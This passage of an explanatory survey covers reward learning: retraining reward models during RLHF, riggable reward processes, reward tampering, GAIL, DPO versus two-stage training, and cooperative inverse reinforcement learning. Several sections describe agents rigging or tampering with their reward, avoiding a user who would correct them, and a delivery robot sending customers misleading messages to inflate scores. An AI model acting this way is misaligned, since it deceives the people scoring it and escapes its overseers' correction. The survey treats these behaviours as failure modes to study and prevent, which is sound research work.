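The second result matters more for practice, but it is weak. Nearly half the comparisons were ties, and all the training runs used the same random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown. The simulated true preferences were also an odd stand-in for human values, because they favoured responses to which the original model assigned high probability, whether or not those responses were true. Winning on TruthfulQA is therefore only indirect evidence that the correction stopped the policy from exploiting the reward model.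 The version with access also declined to answer some harmless questions, such as what percentage of the brain people use, which may have helped it with a judge instructed to penalise confident falsehoods.

Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments are small. The language experiment ran on a laptop and trained only the last layer of the reward model. The derivation also assumes that the reward model's training loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Without this, retraining may not determine a single reward model. The assumption failed at all 81 points where Gauthier and colleagues checked it during the controlled simulation, but the approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one closer to the exact formula. Zeng and colleagues explain that the policy's optimisation problem generally lacks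 the equivalent property too, so reversing the order of the levels does not avoid the difficulty.

### When an agent can choose what it learns

Older research warns against giving an agent this kind of foresight, because an agent that accounts for its influence on the reward may steer the reward towards something easy to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that would limit such steering. The paper describes a learning process by $P(R \mid h)$, the probability it assigns to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations.

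A process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it will learn on average. It is unriggable if, from every point in the history onwards, the average

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. The stronger property is being uninfluenceable. In that case, the correct reward depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts:

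$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

One example is a child who will adopt the career recommended by whichever parent they ask first. Someone who wants to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for becoming one, while someone who wants to be a doctor gets a reward of 1 for becoming one.

| What the parents would say | What the child's choice of parent affects | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
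| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each "banker" or "doctor" with equal chance, independently | The career, if the parents disagree, but not the odds in advance | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother certainly "banker", father certainly "doctor" | The career, with certainty | Riggable |

In the riggable case, a child who maximises the reward they end up with asks the mother. This holds even if asking her lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right, because 10 − 1 still exceeds the 1 available to a doctor. An agent can also learn to avoid asking. Armstrong and colleagues trained one in a small grid world where it could go straight to a banker's money or a doctor's stethoscope. If it asked no one, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right. When both parents were certain to say "doctor",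 the agent avoided them and took the money. It expected 4.9 but earned −0.1 under the correct reward, when it could have earned 0.9.

Making the learning process unriggable prevents some of this behaviour but not all of it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. If it can swap the rewards before the toss, it still has an even chance of learning a reward function that favours a white victory. But it will now always be rewarded when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

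One remedy is to make the agent optimise the reward it *would* have learned under some fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write down in an hour can gain by writing the reward itself, but it gains nothing by interfering if its goal is to maximise what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on. This remedy requires the agent to predict events that never happen. It also conflicts with one attraction of relearning, which is that people can modify the process while it runs. Armstrong and colleagues note that such a process is almost certainly riggable.

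### Judging plans by the current reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a simpler remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed earlier. An agent should judge possible futures by the reward function it has now. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in force at time $t$, and $S_t$ the state of the world. At time $k$, the agent changes its objective as follows:

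$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Making a future reward function more generous counts as success under the first objective but not under the second, which uses the present function to evaluate everything.

In one example, a robot moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its user wants only diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the robot passes by, but the robot can also alter the reward function. A standard agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects them all.

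An agent that judges plans by its current reward can still behave badly if it considers how a new reward would change its later actions. If its current reward is for collecting rocks, it avoids the user, because it would stop collecting them once corrected. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as though it will always follow its current reward. This agent neither seeks nor avoids correction. It takes its usual route past the user, receives the right reward function and collects diamonds instead.

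The result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world rather than its own future contents. An agent with no reason to alter its reward may still alter it by accident. Because it plans without considering future corrections, it may also take steps that are hard to undo, such as pushing a diamond into a corner. An agent that is uncertain about a fixed true reward can plan for corrections, but it relies on a correct model of how people give them.

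### When foresight helps

Each round of ordinary iterated RLHF already resembles this last agent, because training optimises the current reward model as if it would never change. Gauthier and colleagues want to restore the term that Everitt and colleagues want to leave out. Their recommendations differ because they address different kinds of feedback.

Suppose people score outputs directly, and retraining fits the reward model to those scores by least squares, including an adjustable constant. The retrained model's errors on the policy's outputs average zero, since otherwise a different constant would fit better. The policy's average learned reward therefore equals the average score people gave it. A policy optimised for its reward after retraining thus maximises people's scores, while ordinary training maximises reward under the current model. If people compare outputs instead of scoring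 them, the constant cancels out and this equality need not hold, but the policy is still optimised for its learned reward after retraining.

If the scores track the true reward, foresight corrects errors, as in the example of the robot's speed. The outcome changes if the robot can influence the scores. Suppose it can send customers a misleading message about when their parcel arrived, which raises the reported score by 2 but reduces the true reward by 0.5. A policy with perfect foresight sends the message, so at the best speed the score rises from 4 to 6 while the true reward falls from 4 to 3.5.

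The practical correction has the same weakness because it must use people's judgements in place of $U$. Suppose a flattering answer is worth 0, but raters score it at 2 and the reward model currently scores it at 1. The reward model already overrates the answer, but the correction treats it as underrated and raises its score further. Gauthier and colleagues observe that flattery is an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model into overrating it. Their experiments could not reveal this problem because the policy could not change how the simulated judge scored a given response.

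Ordinary training can also lead to manipulation. If the robot sends a few misleading messages by chance and customers give those trips high scores, a reward model that can detect the messages will learn to favour them, and the next policy will send more. Ignoring future retraining removes only the incentive to influence later versions of the reward, for example by avoiding an owner who is about to correct the robot.

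The speed example also shows that a riggable process can have a good result. The learned reward depends on the robot's speed, so the process is riggable by the formal definition, yet a policy with foresight finds the best speed. For that policy, the retrained reward only has to be correct about the behaviour the policy produces, and it can be wrong about everything else. At the best speed the reward is still $2v$, so if an engineer froze it and trained a new robot on it, the new robot would drive as fast as it could. Relearning can thus produce a good policy along with a reward that, once frozen, is useless for training a new one, as in McKinney and colleagues' experiments.

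Zeng and colleagues give the foresight to the reward's designer rather than the policy, so the policy has no incentive to steer how the reward is relearned. But if the designer's objective is to predict feedback on the policy's own outputs, the designer may favour rewards that make behaviour predictable over rewards that make it good.

Better data and a better reward model can often remove the need for foresight. If the owner's robot keeps its scores from two different speeds, and its reward model can represent a curve of the form $av + bv^2$, retraining recovers the true reward exactly and ordinary training stops at 2. Keeping old feedback and enlarging the reward model also reduced over-optimisation in simulations by Wolf and colleagues and by Gauthier and colleagues. Where a policy could influence the people who judge it, these measures are safer to try first because they don't reward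 the policy for changing future feedback.

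## Learning a policy without a separate reward

Errors in a learned reward can be addressed by relearning it, or by training a policy from the data with no separately trained reward. The second approach leaves no finished reward for a later stage to exploit. Behavioural cloning is the simplest such one-stage method. Two later methods are derived mathematically from two-stage procedures, one from IRL followed by reinforcement learning and the other from RLHF, but train for the same result directly.

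### Matching the demonstrator's occupancy measure

Learning a reward takes a lot of computation and doesn't directly tell the learner how to act, so Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone who only wants to imitate an expert should learn one. They worked out which policy results when maximum causal entropy IRL searches over all possible reward functions and reinforcement learning then optimises the one it finds.

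The answer comes from a problem that does not mention rewards. Among all policies with the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator, find the most random one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \eta^{\pi}(s,a) = \eta^{E}(s,a) \ \text{ for every } s, a$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's discounted total entropy over a run, and $\eta^E$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to put a price on violating each constraint:

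$$L(\pi, R) = H(\pi) + \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\big(\eta^{\pi}(s,a) - \eta^{E}(s,a)\big)$$

The Lagrange multipliers $R(s,a)$ are a reward function. When they are fixed, finding the policy that maximises return plus entropy is the usual reinforcement learning step. IRL finds the multipliers that minimise the gap between that maximum and the demonstrator's return. The two stages together therefore solve the original problem, and algorithms that alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy are adjusting the multipliers until the constraints hold.

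The resulting policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. A policy's probability of taking an action in a state is the fraction of visits to that state in which it takes that action, so the resulting policy is also the same as the demonstrator's, provided the second stage keeps the entropy bonus.

Exact matching is a bad aim when data are limited. A hundred recorded trips leave most of a town's turns untried, and to match those trips exactly, the delivery robot would have to avoid every untried turn. Ho and Ermon show that adding a penalty on the reward function during IRL turns exact matching into approximate matching, and that the choice of penalty determines how the method measures a mismatch. If the penalty allows only rewards that are weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, the mismatch is the distance between feature totals that Abbeel and Ng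 used.

GAIL uses a penalty for which the mismatch is whatever a classifier can detect. Let $D(s,a)$ be the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the demonstrator. The objective, as *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) sets it out, is

$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{D}\;\; \sum_{s,a}\Big[\eta^{E}(s,a)\,\log D(s,a) + \eta^{\pi}(s,a)\,\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)\Big] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

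where $\lambda$ is the weight on entropy. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) describes this as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the two occupancy measures.

Suppose the robot currently crosses the yard on half its trips, while the owner does so on 11%. For the best classifier, the probability $D$ that an action came from the owner is 0.11/(0.11 + 0.5) = 0.18 for entering the yard and 0.89/(0.89 + 0.5) = 0.64 for setting out by road. Training uses $-\log(1-D)$ as a temporary reward, which is 0.20 for the yard and 1.02 for the road, so the policy shifts towards the road. Once the two occupancy measures match, every action has $D = 0.5$ and a reward of 0.69, which contains no information about what the owner wants. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that GAIL is not fully an IRL method, because it does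 not recover the reward function.

GAIL still needs reinforcement learning and practice in the environment. But it imitated complex simulated movements much better than competing methods, and it avoids some of the dangers of optimising a learned reward. A robot that parked permanently in a loading bay would be easy to tell apart from the owner, so training would discourage that behaviour. Training also stops the robot from doing better than the owner, because that too would make them easy to tell apart. And GAIL doesn't produce a reward that can be optimised again when the environment changes, a limitation shown by the ant with two disabled legs.

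### Turning RLHF into a single loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the reward model from RLHF, and removes reinforcement learning as well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective of the second stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

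In this formula $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For any reward $r$, the problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of $\pi_r$, the objective is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_r)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy.

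Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ responses of 50 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearrange the formula to express the reward in terms of its own optimal policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Replacing the reward model in the first stage's loss with this expression leaves a loss that contains only the policy:

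$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response people preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\rho(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. Training on this loss is ordinary classification. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, and updates are larger for pairs the policy currently ranks wrongly. Without that weighting, the language model can degenerate.

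Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A a third of the time and B two thirds, and people prefer A in 75% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward is higher than B's by $\log 3$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the two-stage solution multiplies the odds of A by $\exp(\log 3 / 0.5) = 9$, from 1:2 to 9:2, so the trained model gives A 82% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest at the same odds.

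The implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant affects neither preferences nor the best policy. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. But DPO still relies on a behavioural model of the raters. If raters prefer flattering answers to correct ones, DPO trains the policy to flatter, as RLHF would.

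### Testing the value of a reward model

Comparisons by universities, companies and open-source developers have consistently favoured two-stage training, even though the second stage should be a waste of computation if a single loss can do the work of both. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, later published at ICLR 2026.

They first prove that, under idealised conditions, fitting a reward model and then optimising it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly. Every policy defines a reward function, namely the logarithm of the probability it gives to a whole response. Suppose the reward model can represent the reward functions of the available policies and no others. Both fits then maximise the same likelihood over the same functions, so if direct fitting finds the policy $\hat\pi$, reward modelling finds the reward $\log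 \hat\pi$. Optimising that reward with an entropy bonus gives each response a probability proportional to $\exp(\log \hat\pi)$, which is $\hat\pi$ again. This holds for any number of comparisons between any responses, as long as both optimisations are exact. A similar theorem covers DPO with its reference policy if the best unrestricted policies are among those available.

Information theory makes the success of two-stage training even more puzzling. A reward model is computed from the comparisons, so it cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and may contain less. Sampling new responses from the policy and scoring them with the reward model adds no new human judgements. Two familiar arguments for IRL also seem not to apply to language models. A language model usually cannot delete a token, so practice does not teach it to undo mistakes as it would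 teach a robot. Developers commonly use reward models at least as large as the policy, so the reward model is not obviously simpler than the policy.

For their experiments, Swamy and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They fitted a reward model to the same human comparisons that they used for DPO, starting from the same fine-tuned model and adding one layer to produce a score. They then sampled 25 summaries for each post, ranked them with the reward model and trained the policy on the best and worst, again with the DPO loss. This is a form of online DPO, meaning DPO on responses sampled from a policy in training. The two routes therefore differed only in the data that reached the policy. GPT-4o judged the results against summaries written by people, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports these win rates, averaged over three runs:

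| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human summaries only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Direct (DPO), one pass through the comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Direct (DPO), two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Through a reward model, from the fine-tuned policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Through a reward model, from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Extra training does not explain the difference, because the two policies in each pair (49.7% and 56.1%, 52.2% and 59.3%) started from the same point and took the same number of steps. The reward model also improved a policy that had already learned directly from the same comparisons.

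### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations for the gap before settling on a sixth. One is that samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves, but a reward model trained on the old data labelled those samples. A second is that DPO fails to keep the policy near its reference. DPO controls the divergence only through the compared responses, so the data would have to cover everything the policy might write. This probably contributes, but adding an explicit divergence penalty to DPO has not closed the gap in other experiments.

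A third explanation is that the additional samples make optimisation easier, even when the existing data already determine the solution. But nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%. A fourth explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data. When Swamy and colleagues replaced the comparisons with a narrower set, drawn only from the fine-tuned model and labelled by GPT-4o, a reward model still raised the DPO policy's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

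The tests did not rule out the fifth explanation, that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses, but it seemed incomplete because separate reward models also predicted preferences better on familiar kinds of response. For the smaller model, their average likelihood on held-out comparisons was 0.593, against 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward and 0.567 for an implicit reward trained without a reference policy. All three started from the same model and used the same data, so the difference had to have another cause.

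Swamy and colleagues' own explanation draws on Ng and Russell's argument that a reward is simpler than a policy. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. The first stage therefore learns a fairly simple reward, and the second finds a policy that is optimal for it. Direct training has to choose among all policies, including many that are optimal only for complicated rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that direct training would give the same result if it could search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, but they know of no practical way to restrict the search like this other than learning a reward first.

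A policy can be harder to learn even though each policy corresponds to one reward. A judge scores a finished summary, whereas the policy's probability for the first word has to reflect how good all the possible continuations are. If $r(\xi)$ is the reward of a complete response $\xi$, the value of adding token $a$ to the text $s$ so far is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{\xi \text{ beginning with } s,a} \exp\big(r(\xi)\big)$$

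The policy's outputs, before it converts them into probabilities, are these values up to a constant for each $s$. Computing the reward from a policy only requires adding up logarithms, but finding the policy for a given reward means solving a reinforcement learning problem, and DPO has to learn the solution from the comparisons.

The experiments support this. When reward models chose the best of up to 25 summaries, one much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of the same size, and one much larger gave no clear improvement. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the advantage would disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, where little planning is needed, the win rate was 21.9% with DPO and 23.2% after further training through a reward model. They also tried ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with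 a hidden reference summary. Judging by this score requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. DPO scored 0.354 and the reward model route scored 0.352.

These two tests changed other things besides the difficulty of judging. GPT-4o supplied the preferences for two-word summaries, although the experiment with the narrower data suggests that this alone would not remove the advantage. All the evidence comes from small models and one kind of task. The second stage also used a single batch of samples, whereas most RLHF systems sample continually.

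In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that implicit reward models often generalise worse than separate ones trained on the same data with the same loss, but they reject the claim that the difficulty of generation is the cause. They attribute the gap to implicit models' greater reliance on particular tokens. An implicit reward is calculated from the probabilities of exact words, so a paraphrase with the same meaning can receive a very different score. Both explanations predict that a separate reward model will often do better. They differ on whether its advantage should grow as good responses become harder to produce, which Swamy and colleagues expect for tasks that require longer planning.

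### When each route does better

The agreement theorem requires reward models and policies of matching power. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, ask what happens when that condition fails, in an analysis known as the RLHF and DPO dichotomy. With unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, the outcome depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the available policies include the best one:

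| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy is available | Both find it | DPO finds it, RLHF may not |
| Best policy is not available | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either can win |

The top right case resembles the earlier example of a reward model that could represent only a straight-line function of summary length. RLHF optimises the policy against that straight-line reward. DPO trains no separate reward model, so here it avoids that model's errors and can learn the right length if the policy is flexible and the data are suitable.

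The bottom left case occurs because DPO uses the same policy to represent people's preferences and to produce responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when the policy is limited, DPO finds the closest approximation to the true reward that the policy can express, and that which approximation is closest depends partly on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

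For example, suppose a short answer has a reward of 3, a medium one 0 and a long one 1. The reference policy gives each a third of the time, and training can only make answers steadily more likely or steadily less likely as they get longer. If 90% of comparisons are between medium and long answers, and the rest are split between the other two pairs, DPO mostly learns that longer is better. At $\beta = 1$ it produces long answers 52% of the time and short ones 18%, and the average reward falls from 1.33 to 1.05, even with unlimited, perfectly consistent comparisons. A reward model that can score each length separately learns all three values, and the second stage then trains the same limited policy to give short answers 91% of the time, for an average reward of 2.7. The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds adjustable variables to the implicit reward so that the policy does not have to represent all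 of it.

When neither the reward model nor the policy model is adequate, RLHF and DPO give equally good policies if the two models can represent the same rewards. Online DPO can beat both in that case, but in this analysis people label the new responses, which gives online DPO information that the other two methods lack. If the models can't represent the same rewards, either RLHF or DPO may be better.

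Shi and colleagues also study how the methods perform with few comparisons. In their task, a model chooses two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a suitable reward-learning method has an error of about $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is at least about $d/n$. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, the reward-learning error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. DPO doesn't benefit from the simple reward because the value of the first token also depends on what the reference model is likely to write next, which can involve all the features.

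This result has limited practical relevance. The better bound comes from a method that must search for the few features that matter, which can be very slow. A faster method has a guaranteed error of about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies only once $n$ reaches roughly $d^2$, or a million comparisons in this example, and by then the faster method's guarantee is 0.008, which is larger than $d/n$, at 0.001. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), who propose a different second stage in *DDO-RM*, also caution that the strongest separations rest on stylised constructions.

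Small experiments fit the general pattern. Shi and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter language model, using an existing model of harmlessness as the true reward. Two-stage training did better than online DPO when they froze half the policy's layers and supplied the true reward, and worse when the policy was fully trainable but the reward model was weak. A separate reward model's advantage over DPO's implicit one grew as the number of comparisons fell from 9,000 to 1,000.

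### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward for a policy to exploit, but too much training can still make its results worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, using seven strengths of the divergence penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human summaries.

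As the policy moved further from the reference, win rates first rose and then fell. Policies with a weak penalty often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, also fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The decline was smaller for the largest models and for IPO, whose loss is lowest at a fixed margin between the two responses, so training has no incentive to widen it further. Correcting for the length of summaries did not remove the problem.

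The cause differs from that in RLHF, where the optimiser searches for responses that the reward model overrates. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of compared responses change relative to each other, so it doesn't determine how much probability goes to everything else. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain only two comparisons, both between the first two responses, with each winning once. If the reference policy gives all three equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the first two have equal probability. A policy that gives them 50% each minimises the loss, and so does one that gives them 1% each and the third response 98%.

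Rafailov and colleagues checked this in a small artificial environment, using a single comparison between two action sequences. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, and the probability of the compared sequences fell. A separate reward model can also be badly wrong about unseen responses. But the second stage of RLHF samples from the policy as it trains, so the divergence penalty applies to the responses the policy produces, and developers can examine the reward model's scores for them.

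DPO's own measurements are little help in detecting when further training is making the policy worse. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately the implicit reward predicted preferences and how good the policy's summaries were. The training loss was no better a guide to summary quality. Developers therefore need some outside judgement of the policy's responses to know when to stop training, as they do with RLHF.

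Developers who train with DPO can still calculate the implicit reward of any response by comparing the probabilities that the trained and reference models give it. This score may expose some mistakes, but correcting it requires retraining the policy, and it tends to be less reliable than a separate reward. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that the implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicitly trained reward model, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In the summarisation experiments, a separate reward model was also significantly better at ranking a DPO policy's own outputs. Developers may therefore still want a reward model as a check, although one fitted to the same comparisons will share the raters' mistakes.

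## Assistance games, in which one policy learns and acts

DPO combines reward learning and optimisation during training, but its objective, like that of RLHF, gives the policy no direct incentive to find out more about what a user wants. In an assistance game, the policy does both as it acts. It starts out uncertain about the reward and gets more reward if it acts on better information, so finding out what a person wants becomes part of helping them.

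### A reward that only the human knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in the plan of inferring a person's reward and giving it to a robot. First, the robot would adopt the person's desires as its own. A robot that infers from someone's morning behaviour that they want coffee should not want to drink coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximising the person's reward. The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL relies on the assumption that people act efficiently, as if they were alone, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what a button does.

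Their proposal is a game between a human and a robot:

1. Chance selects a starting state and a parameter $\theta$, which determines the reward function. Both players know how likely each $\theta$ is, but only the human sees which one came up.
2. At every step, both players see the current state $s$ and choose actions, $a^H$ for the human and $a^R$ for the robot.
3. Both receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, and see each other's action. The environment then moves to its next state.

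The robot can base its choices only on the states and actions so far, so it never observes its reward. The two players' policies are good if together they have a high expected return.

The game's rules do not mention teaching or learning, but the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because both gain when the robot knows more about $\theta$. In an earlier model, by Alan Fern and colleagues, the person was part of the robot's environment and so had no reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell uses the term "assistance game" broadly, and in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP applied it to inverse reward design and to a game about whether a machine lets people switch it off.

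The game also removes some of the incentives for manipulation that arise when a reward is relearned. The game sets $\theta$ at random before the first step, so the robot's actions can reveal it but cannot change it, which makes the learning process what Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable. Only the true reward counts, so the delivery robot would do better not to send customers the misleading message that raised its reported score. This protection fails if the robot's model of people leaves out the effect of such messages, because the robot will then treat the higher score as favourable evidence about $\theta$.

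### One decision problem under uncertainty

For a human with a fixed policy, the robot's side of the game is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see part of the state and instead keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each thing the hidden part could be. Here the hidden part is $\theta$, and the human's behaviour is part of how the environment works. After each human action, the robot updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

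$$b'(\theta) \;\propto\; b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s,\theta)$$

Suppose the owner wants a parcel to go either to the bakery or to the chemist, and the robot considers both equally likely. The owner then picks up a cake box, which happens on 95% of days when the parcel is for the bakery and 5% of days when it is for the chemist. The robot's belief that the parcel is for the bakery rises from 50% to 95%. The policy $\pi^H$ plays the same role as the behavioural model in IRL, so errors in it distort the robot's belief as they would distort a learned reward.

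The value of a state now depends on the belief as well:

$$V(s,b) = \max_{a^R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta) + \gamma\,V(s',b')\big]$$

The updated belief $b'$ on the right-hand side distinguishes this from a two-stage method. An action that provides better information leads to a more valuable $b'$, so the robot may choose it even if it earns no immediate reward. A standard two-stage method stops learning before it starts planning, so in effect it plans with $b$ in place of $b'$ and assigns no value to information.

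Finding the best pair of policies is harder when the human's policy can change too. The general problem of two cooperating players with private information can take doubly exponential time to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the problem for assistance games by imagining a coordinator who gives both players their instructions before the human sees $\theta$. Such a coordinator would usually have to track everything each player might have privately observed. In this game $\theta$ is the only private information, so the hidden state is just the state of the world together with $\theta$, which gives $|S| \times |\Theta|$ possibilities. There is therefore a best pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief about $\theta$, and the human's depend on those and $\theta$ itself.

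The coordinator still has many instructions to choose from, because each one must give the human an action for every possible $\theta$. With four actions and ten possible rewards, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible instructions at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces this work by using the fact that the human knows the reward, which lets the calculation find the human's best action for each $\theta$ separately, without comparing every combination.

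A best pair of policies is also useful only if both players follow it. Engineers can program the robot to follow its policy, but an owner who doesn't know the agreed signals will not use them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this coordination problem to later work.

### Why an expert's behaviour is not the best lesson

An example in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" shows what a human can gain by teaching a robot. The two make paperclips, worth $\theta$ each, and staples, worth $1-\theta$ each, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

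A human who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item is worth more. If $\theta = 0.49$, this means two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5, about 0.25 on average, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human had made one of each item instead, the pair would have been worth 1, which is 0.02 less. But the robot would then have made 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

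Making two staples leads to a total of 92 staples, worth $92(1-\theta)$, and making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. The two values are equal at $\theta = 41/92$, so the human should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. A human acting alone would make one of each only at exactly 0.5.

In this example the robot does all its learning first and then works unsupervised. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in such a game the robot should maximise reward under the average $\theta$ of its belief. Standard IRL is therefore the robot's best response to a human who acts as an expert would when working alone. But the human's best response to an IRL robot is often to act differently, so designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption that demonstrations are optimal.

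"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared expert and teaching demonstrations on a grid with several areas of high and low reward, using 500 random reward functions. A simulated expert went straight to the best area and stayed, which told the robot little about anywhere else. A simulated teacher accepted less reward in order to show the robot other good areas. The robot, which used maximum entropy IRL, had significantly lower regret after watching the teacher. It learned best when it expected a moderately reliable human. If it expected perfection, many reward functions led to the same predicted path, so the teacher could not signal which was right. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing. The teacher in these tests knew how the robot learned, which an ordinary user may not.

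### Asking, preparing and watching

Rohin Shah and colleagues made the broader case against separating learning from acting in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL. They compare a system that has one module for working out what people want and another for pursuing it to a system that does both in a single process of reasoning. The second system has an advantage because its plans can depend on what it expects to learn later.

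Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward of 10 for taking the parcel to the right address and 0 for the wrong one, with no discounting. If it picks an address at once, it earns 5 on average. If it asks the owner, it earns 9, because the interruption annoys the owner and reduces the reward by 1. But the robot has to load the parcel and drive to the high street whichever address is right, so it can do those steps first. If the owner meanwhile writes the customer's name on an invoice as part of the day's work, the robot can then read the name and earn 10.

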